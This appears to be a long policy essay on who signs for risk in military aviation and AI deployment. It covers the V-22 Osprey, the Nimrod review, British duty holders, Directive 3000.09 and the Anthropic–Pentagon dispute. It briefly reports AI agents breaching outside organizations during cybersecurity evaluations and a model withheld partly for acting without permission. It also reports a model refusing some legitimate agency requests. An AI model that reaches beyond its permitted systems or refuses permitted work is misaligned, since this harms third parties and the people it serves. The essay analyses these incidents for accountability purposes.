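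| Breakdown | 19 open, 9 being monitored | 12 Serious, 16 Medium |

The figures come from GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), testimony to Congress by Moldafsky, a GAO director, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), and coverage of the Navy's review in The Air Current (2025) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years*, 2025).

Officials had accepted some of the old risks the aircraft flew with but had never reached a decision on others, so they did not simply sign for these 28 risks and forget them. The program office calls a risk "closed" when the planned fixes are in place and the office has accepted what remains. It had closed 45 of the 79 risks it had assessed since 2010. It calls a risk "open" when it has identified the risk but not yet analyzed or responded to it. The Air Current found, however, that some unresolved risks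 on the Navy's list do count as accepted or controlled.

The worst case is a metal flaw in the gears that drive the V-22 Osprey's rotors. The problem went back to 2006, but the program office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, four months after a gearbox failed off Japan and eight airmen died. The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* (2024) reports that ten other components failed in flight from the same defect in the decade before that crash. Pilots did not know about the defect, although the manufacturer and the program office did.

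The Osprey program appears to have recorded the risk from the aircraft's clutch and left it unresolved. It saw the clutch slip and re-engage violently in 2010, and rated the risk Serious. It redesigned parts and changed procedures, but had no effective safeguard against the worst outcome until 2023. In June 2022 the fault brought down a Marine Osprey in California and killed all five aboard.

Nobody forced a decision on the V-22 Osprey's safety risks, partly because NAVAIR checks an aircraft's airworthiness strictly at the start but does not regularly revisit it. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) reports that three earlier reviews, in 2001, 2009 and 2017, had no means of tracking whether anyone carried out their advice. The three services also had different priorities, and funding shifted. A nine-year-old risk has probably outlasted two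 or three program managers, each of whom could see it as something a predecessor had dealt with.

Grading risks one at a time also hides their total. Suppose that each of the 12 Serious risks had a five-in-a-million chance per flight hour of destroying an Osprey. Together they would destroy one about every 17,000 flight hours. But the Remote band is so wide that the combined risk would still be Remote and therefore Serious, so the same official would sign for all twelve risks as for one.

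In the program's defense, a U.S. Marine Corps briefing credits it with eliminating 29 catastrophic risks since 2006. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) also objects that GAO attributes accidents with very different causes to the aircraft itself, and that it separates mechanical risks too sharply from maintainer fatigue and limited training. The second objection has some merit, although GAO itself criticized the program office for leaving staffing and training out of its risk analysis. None of this explains why a formal decision on the gear defect came only after a crash.

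The Navy's remedy is to review every risk yearly, starting in January 2025, and to brief the people who fly the aircraft on open risks each year, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025). This is an improvement, but it came late. The rules for urgent equipment already require a new decision every two years, so a launcher rushed to a war zone would have come up for review several times while the risk from the Osprey's gears remained open. Full repairs of the gears and the clutch will take until 2033 or 2034. All five of GAO's recommendations, including one to assign clear responsibility for resolving known risks, were still open in July 2026. NAVAIR did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether anyone had faced consequences.

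### Tests that reached outsiders before any release

The company rules described earlier place the most important sign-off at release, but in 2026 models still being tested or trained reached other people's systems before then. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

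Someone authorized each of these planned tests by setting it up and starting it, but that is different from accepting a risk on behalf of Hugging Face. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, an engineer could start a test without reaching the point where the company's rules call for a senior executive's signature.

A company runs a capability test to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, so the test has to come before the rules that depend on its result. Evaluators also often switch off a model's refusals and filters to learn the worst it could do. The model being tested may therefore be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get, even though it is subject to less strict procedures.

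The Pentagon makes the decision to accept risk earlier, before a trial exposes anyone, and gives a say to the command whose people are on the range. An AI test that can reach the internet in effect exposes everyone to risk.

Even establishing whose test it was can take time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In Anthropic's case, at least one test dated from April, and the disclosure came at the end of July.

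Developers run some of these tests with outside firms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When an outside firm builds the simulated network and the developer supplies the model, the Nimrod problem can return, because the developer may assume that the contractor has sealed the network while the contractor assumes that the developer is watching the model. Halting the work was sensible, but for a lasting fix, the contract should name the person who confirms before each series of tests that the network is closed, and the person who can stop a run.

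A contract can divide the work between the two firms, but it can't make a victim seek compensation from the contractor first. California sued OpenAI itself over the Hugging Face break-in. Winning that suit would make a company liable, though, and it may take years to show which person should have checked.

OpenAI responded by pausing some training, adding monitoring that can halt suspicious activity, and promising new rules. After another incident on September 20, this time during a training run, it said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed releasing its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. Delaying a launch protects customers and the people they might attack,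 but it does much less for a company whose systems a model reaches from a poorly isolated test.

Internal deployment raises a similar difficulty, because staff may use a model for months to write code or run experiments, with access to company systems and the internet, before the public learns that it exists. OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves to internal use, but the system card, the fullest public account of a model's dangers, comes with release, so a model that is never released may never have one. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from its use by customers but did not by itself determine what employees could do with it. California, New York and Illinois ask for regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which help regulators learn about the problem but give them no say before internal use begins.

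A company could move the decision to the moment when a model first gets tools or a network connection. There may be thousands of runs a day, so an executive couldn't sign for each one. Instead, one person could sign for each test environment, a month at a time, after checking what it can reach. Engineers could then start as many runs inside it as they liked.

### Many hands and moral crumple zones

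The pattern behind the Nimrod is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson thought we should ask what each person contributed, including by failing to act, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little, and blaming the whole group, because then no one has to answer.

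Haddon-Cave did roughly this with his ten names. The Osprey also fits Thompson's account, but there the people responsible came one after another over 15 or 20 years, and each program manager added a small delay. The patrol vehicles fit less well because plenty of people in the MOD knew of the gap. Asking Thompson's questions would probably spread a little blame over a long list of them, which is fair but not much use, because the MOD needed somebody whose job was to speak up.

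Thompson also considers the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. He does not think it removes responsibility, because a person who causes a harm is still one of its causes even if someone else would have done it. AI companies make a version of this excuse when they argue that releasing a model adds little marginal risk.

The opposite mistake is to blame one person too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Her examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused on the operators and pilots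 and gave less attention to the design of the controls.

The Osprey crash off Japan shows how accountability gets lost. The Air Force's investigation found that the gearbox had failed, but it also faulted the pilot for not landing sooner after the warnings began. He may well have had time to land. But the program office had not passed on its earlier findings about the gearbox, as Moldafsky told Congress, and those findings could have changed how the crew responded. It is hard to judge the pilot's decision without considering what he had reason to think the warnings meant.

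The statistics can mislead in the same way. Human error in operating the aircraft accounts for 138 of the 242 causes reported for serious Osprey accidents, against 73 for failed parts. But that category includes poor supervision, training and risk management, so some of the errors were made by people who were not aboard.

In the AI incidents, the engineer or contractor who set up the test is most likely to take the blame, because the word "misconfigured" directs attention to whoever entered the settings. But if one wrong setting can connect a capable model to strangers' computers, somebody more senior chose to rely on that setting, and it would be more useful to investigate that choice.

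### The duty holder

The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recommended changes that deal with both mistakes. The government accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer and an "entirely new Duty Holder structure". A duty holder is a named person who is legally answerable for the risk to life from an activity he or she controls.

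British military aviation has three levels of duty holder. The first is usually the commander of an air station or equivalent unit, the second is a more senior officer who oversees several units, and the third is the head of the service. Their duty covers their own people, passengers and others who come into contact with the flying, and members of the public whom the flying could hurt.

The duty is to make the risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a test from British safety law. Under it, a safeguard is required unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes. Without a latch, the launcher's rack had about a 2 percent chance of killing someone over the launcher's life, and the latch removes nearly all of that risk. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so a simple cost-benefit comparison makes the latch worth about £40,000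 per launcher. A £5,000 latch is obviously required. Even a £60,000 latch probably is, because its cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. An American official signing for the same rack must have the right rank and be willing to accept the risk, but no such test limits how much risk he or she may accept.

If the local duty holder can't get the risk down to that level, they either stop the activity or pass the risk up in writing to the next duty holder, who may have the money to fix it. Unlike the American official who accepts an aircraft's hazards, the person answerable for the risk in Britain can ground the aircraft.

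Among the earlier cases, duty holders would have helped most with the patrol vehicles. A commander answerable for the risk to soldiers' lives couldn't have waited for "any user" to ask for a better vehicle. The Nimrod's duty holder would still have needed BAE's engineers, but would have had a personal reason to ask why so many hazards were open. The Osprey would be harder because three services fly it, so one gearbox would have three chains of duty holders. None of them could have made better steel arrive sooner, but they would have needed to know about the defect to do their job, and they could have limited flying until the crews knew too.

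### Caution, and blame without control

One complaint about this system is that it makes people too careful. An officer who could face a court over a death, but nothing comparable for cancelling a training flight, will tend to stop flights when in doubt. Critics can point to the RAF's air cadet gliders, which the service paused flying in 2014 over doubts about airworthiness. Many of them stayed on the ground for years.

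The worry is reasonable, and it resembles the trouble with giving a safety chief a veto. But unlike a safety chief, a duty holder such as a station commander also has to produce trained crews and fly missions, so he or she feels much of the effect of stopping. The legal test also allows for cost and doesn't require anyone to remove every risk. Still, if commanders lose promotions for missed sorties and almost never face a court, they may lean toward too much risk instead.

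The more serious objection is that the duty holder may get blame without control. A station commander doesn't design gearboxes or set the budget for spares, and relies on a project team elsewhere for nearly all information about the aircraft. Elish might call the post an official version of the moral crumple zone. British law makes the problem worse, because individual Crown servants can be prosecuted under the Health and Safety at Work Act but the Crown can't. A court could convict the officer, while the ministry could receive only a formal censure from the safety regulator.

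The officer does control whether the aircraft flies, which is what exposes people to the risk. Referring a risk upward by letter also moves the responsibility to someone with more money and authority, and leaves a record if that person does nothing. This works in peacetime if the senior officer takes the letter seriously. It works less well in a war, when a commander who stops flying may leave other troops without support and superiors have strong reasons to send the letter back. It also fails if the project team doesn't tell the officer about the hazard, so engineers and contractors must have a duty to do so.

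The US Army has recently given release decisions to the executives accountable for delivery, rather than to a duty holder accountable for the people exposed to the risk.

### Could an AI company have one?

The nearest civilian equivalent is in British banking. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have had to hold written statements of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban them personally. In 2023 a regulator at the Bank of England fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to check that a supplier was ready for TSB's 2018 move of customer accounts to a new system, after which many customers lost access. A company that relies on a testing contractor's word that a network is sealed is in a similar position.

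At an AI company, the chief executive is the wrong person to hold the duty at the lowest level, because he or she already decides on release and can't know what every test environment connects to. The head of safety usually knows the hazards but doesn't run the computers. The best choice is probably whoever runs the infrastructure that models train and run on, because that person can see what is running and switch it off. A more senior executive could hold the duty for each model across testing, internal use and release, with the chief executive above both. The duty would cover risks to outsiders, as it does in British aviation, so someone would have been responsible for the risk to Hugging Face before the test began.

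Excess caution is a smaller problem here than on an air station, since delaying a test by a few days rarely leads to deaths, though it can be expensive and hold back some useful defensive research. Control is a larger problem, because nobody fully understands what a frontier model will do, so a duty holder could be answerable for behavior that no engineer predicted. Punishing someone for that alone would be unfair, but the law could hold them responsible for failing to take reasonable steps, such as checking the network, arranging monitoring and stopping the run when warned. An infrastructure chief can do these things, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged activity already requires something similar of its staff.

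The practicability test would be harder to apply to AI models. The latch calculation needed a probability and a number of deaths, and both are mostly guesses for a model's part in a future cyberattack. But marginal risk would be much less useful as an excuse under the test, because a developer's duty to reduce the risk from its own system does not shrink when a competitor's system is worse.

A company could adopt all this tomorrow as an internal policy. That would help somewhat, but the company could still dismiss the duty holder for stopping a profitable run, or abolish the post. The British officer's position rests on law and regulation that the air station can't change. The equivalent for an AI company would be a statute that requires it to file the duty holder's name with a regulator, protects that person from retaliation, and lets the regulator act against both the person and the firm.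 The EU's Code already asks companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk among their executives, and Illinois's auditors will check whether senior staff have real authority, so either could be a starting point.

Whenever a duty holder leaves, the successor should sign for the full list of open risks, including the date each first appeared. This rule would be easy to adopt and doesn't need a statute. Under it, each new Osprey program manager would have had to sign for a defect dating from 2006. At AI companies, where people change jobs quickly and a model may be in service for less than a year, the list would be shorter and signed more often.

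## When the military fields a frontier model

A duty holder at an AI company could answer for a model through testing, internal use and release, but couldn't see how it was used once the military installed it on a classified network. The company accepted the risks of general use, such as a criminal asking for help with a cyberattack. The military may use the same model to rank targets or sift intelligence, and the company may never have tested it for those uses. Because a risk acceptance covers only specified conditions of use, somebody in the government has to accept the new risk.

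If the Army put a frontier model in the truck-mounted launcher, the model could advise the crew on which drones look hostile, or it could pick targets and fire without the crew's permission. The Army would need very different approvals for the two uses, even though the model is the same.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The policy doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum level.

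Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The review in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies to new autonomous weapons and to existing weapons that gain autonomy, so it could cover a launcher that fires by itself. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, or if the enemy's likely countermeasures do.

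In both the 2012 and 2023 editions, the Department of Defense exempted human-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks. It also exempted some nonlethal weapons, such as jammers used against equipment. A launcher that guarded a base against drone swarms under a soldier's supervision would therefore not need the review, but the Army would need the three approvals to send the same launcher to hunt the people flying the drones.

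The review doesn't cover laboratory work or field experiments. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive either stage of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the review.

The waiver is defensible in a war, and it leaves one identifiable person responsible. But it removes all three reviewers, probably for a weapon that has been tested less than most.

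The 2019 statement may mean only that the services had built few weapons of this kind, or it may mean that they rarely decided a weapon qualified. A working group drawn from seven offices, including the testing director's, now advises them on whether a weapon qualifies (DefenseScoop, 2023). They need the advice because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

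In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and as of early December the department does not appear to have published a new edition.

Military doctrine is moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on an unpublished April 2026 revision that describes future systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

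### A model that only gives advice

The launcher that only advises its crew is not an autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review. Under the software rule described earlier, a program manager might be able to accept the risk alone.

How much safer the version with a crew is depends on how many false alarms the crew catches. Suppose that 200 friendly drones and two hostile ones pass the base each day, and that the model mistakes one friendly drone in 100 for a hostile one. The crew then gets about two false alarms a day, as many as there are real attacks. If the crew catches nine false alarms in ten, it shoots down a friendly drone every five days. If the crew is tired, has seconds to decide and catches only half, it shoots one down every day, compared with two a day for a launcher that fires by itself. The review treats the two versions as different in kind, but a busy crew can make them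 nearly the same.

### The authorizing official

Every piece of software on a military network needs approval from an authorizing official, a senior person who formally accepts the security risk of running it and signs an authorization to operate. The official considers who can reach the system, where its data goes, and which weaknesses an attacker could use. They can refuse the authorization or attach conditions and an expiry date to it.

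Anthropic's model Claude did well under this kind of scrutiny. In June 2025 the government authorized it for some of the most sensitive unclassified work, and Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Those checks cover how well a company and its product protect information. An official could authorize Claude in good faith without knowing whether it can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one. The official may also never learn that a unit has started using an authorized chatbot to rank targets.

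The department has handled this problem better for software written with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since September 8, 2026. Developers stay fully accountable for AI-written code, a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and projects must record which model versions they used. If a model rewrote the launcher's firing software, the instruction would make clear who had to check it. A similar rule for AI advice on targets would be at least as useful.

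### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) sent its new AI strategy to Pentagon leaders and the combatant commanders on January 9. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University reported that Secretary Hegseth said the department would treat barriers in testing, contracting and authority to operate as operational risks.

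This has some merit, because a unit that waits a year for a useful tool also runs a risk, and few people formally accept that risk. But many of the safeguards in earlier sections are department policy rather than law. The board can't waive operational testing for major weapons, because Congress requires it. Directive 3000.09 and the graded signatures for hazards are only policy, and on a plain reading the board could waive both. It is unclear whether it would try, since the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive its requirements.

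In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions, but it sets no maximum error rate for software. A use can therefore be lawful even when nobody knows whether the model is reliable enough for it. If the board has also waived the tests, the company cannot use the contract to insist on them.

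### Anthropic's two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

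Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the first objection but would strengthen the second.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered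 every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief. Hegseth announced the designation the same day.

The government's best argument is that a commander backed by an elected government has a better claim to accept risks for the public than a chief executive has, as the discussion of consent showed. It can also argue that "lethal autonomous warfare" has no settled meaning, so an officer defending a base against a drone swarm might have to wonder whether the contract allowed it. Models do sometimes refuse work. In 2025, Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That was the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it, but a commander can't wait for a fix during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI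 Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't supply a critical system and keep control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knew how its model fails and told the customer. Manufacturers routinely set operating limits, such as an aircraft's rated speed, and a buyer who exceeds them has been warned. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Anthropic asked only to be allowed not to sell its model for two purposes.

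Anthropic asked for more than an aircraft manufacturer usually gets. A military official can normally exceed a manufacturer's limit by accepting the risk and signing for it, but Anthropic wanted a ban that no official could override. On weapons, it might have been enough for the company to put its warning in writing and for the department to require a very senior official's signature to override it. This wouldn't have settled the disagreement about surveillance, which was more about what a government should be able to do to its citizens than about reliability.

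### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different statutes. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
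| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions the memorandum was meant to justify. It first claimed that Anthropic kept a way into its deployed models, but later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

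For the majority in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorized work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that they didn't matter under the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

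The two courts were mostly looking at different things, so both can be right even though they seem to disagree about a fact. Lin found that Anthropic could neither technically enforce the limits in the military contract nor see how the department used Claude. Katsas was concerned that Anthropic's training could make a later version of the model refuse. That concern would seem to apply to every vendor, since any company that trains a model could do the same. Anthropic differs in having announced its objections in advance.

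The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in department work, but the September ruling doesn't shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. The government opposed it on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case.

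The ruling may also affect what other companies are willing to disclose. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They have a point, because a vendor that believes its model is unfit for a task now has a commercial reason not to tell the customer.

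### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published some of the terms. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI reportedly accepted the department's standard outright. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions plans to put xAI's Grok model on classified and unclassified networks.

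| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Means of enforcing the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | The contract only |
| OpenAI | Not where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance | The contract, its own filters, cleared staff, use only from data centers |
| xAI | Any lawful use, by press accounts | Any lawful use, by press accounts | None published |

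OpenAI's wording on weapons adds little to what the department already required of itself. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which is a looser standard than human control. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the 2023 version of the policy, so a weaker new directive would not weaken the contract. But the 2023 version already includes the Deputy Secretary's waiver. The technical limits probably matter more, because a weapon that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link can't rely on a model in a distant data center.

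Those technical limits may not last. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's filters can block a request, so they may conflict with this policy. Companies that repeatedly violate the policy can lose their contracts. To keep such a company, an agency needs a waiver, which lasts at most a year and which the agency head must personally report to the White House. The memorandum does not require a similar report when an agency skips a test.

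The government has good reason to want this control, since nobody would buy a launcher that its maker could switch off. But this control removes the main safety advantage that AI companies have over weapons makers, the ability to fix or withdraw a faulty model overnight. If the company can't change the model without permission and can't see how the military uses it, the military has to notice any faults itself.

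### The combined arrangement on the five tests

The rules clearly identify who decides on an autonomous weapon, but responsibility is divided for a model that only gives advice. The authorizing official is responsible for security, a program manager may be responsible for software hazards, and the commander is responsible for the strike. None of them clearly has the job of deciding whether the model is good enough for the task.

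How senior an official must sign off depends on the kind of system, not on how much harm it could do. A single gun turret that fires by itself may need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while a model that recommends thousands of targets across a war may need approval from none of them, even though a small flaw in it could kill far more people.

Troops have a say over serious hazards in a weapons program, but they may not have one over a chatbot that a unit reaches through a website, because it may never become a weapons program. Civilians near a target have no representative in either case. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have protected some people outside the military, but only Americans.

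When the military fields a frontier model, the written record is worse than it is for weapons or commercial models alone. A company's system card describes its commercial model, but Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has different safeguards. The April doctrine is not public, and most of the contracts are secret.

Outsiders have little power to stop the military from using a model in a particular way. Courts have reviewed whether the Pentagon may punish a vendor, which is a different question from whether a model is fit for war. The testing director must agree before some urgent weapons go into production, but may have no role when a unit adapts a general-purpose tool for its own use.

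### Risks between the two signatures

Some risks have a signature on neither side, or one that was meant for something else.

| Risk | What the company accepted | What the military accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives bad advice on targets | The risks of general use, which may not include targeting | The security of the software, and perhaps its hazards |
| A new version behaves differently | The new version, for general use | Often only the old version |
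| The model misbehaves in an offensive cyber operation | Misuse by customers | No senior review, because Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber operations |
| Analysts use it for lawful surveillance on a vast scale | Depends on the contract | Agency heads and commanders answer for civil liberties, without a set review |

The second risk, a change of model, is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after it began releasing the model's predecessor, and held Astra back partly because it acted without permission. A department that replaced the predecessor with Astra would change a weapon's behavior without changing the weapon itself. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review if the algorithms "substantially differ", but someone has to notice the difference. By the same arithmetic as for the launcher's rack, the model would have to handle about 3,000 friendly drones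 without a mistake to show that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. That would take 15 days of traffic at the base, and the count would restart with each new version.

The department could close much of the gap by requiring a signature for each use of a model. The company would list in writing what it had tested and what it thought the model couldn't do. One official would accept the risk for a particular task and model version. The company would have no veto, but a more senior official would have to sign to override its warning. The military would also report failures to the company, which otherwise has no way of learning about them.

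It would work less well for surveillance, where the people exposed don't know it and the official who signs wants the information. Congress should decide whether the government may surveil its own citizens, and the phrase "any lawful use" leaves that decision to Congress.
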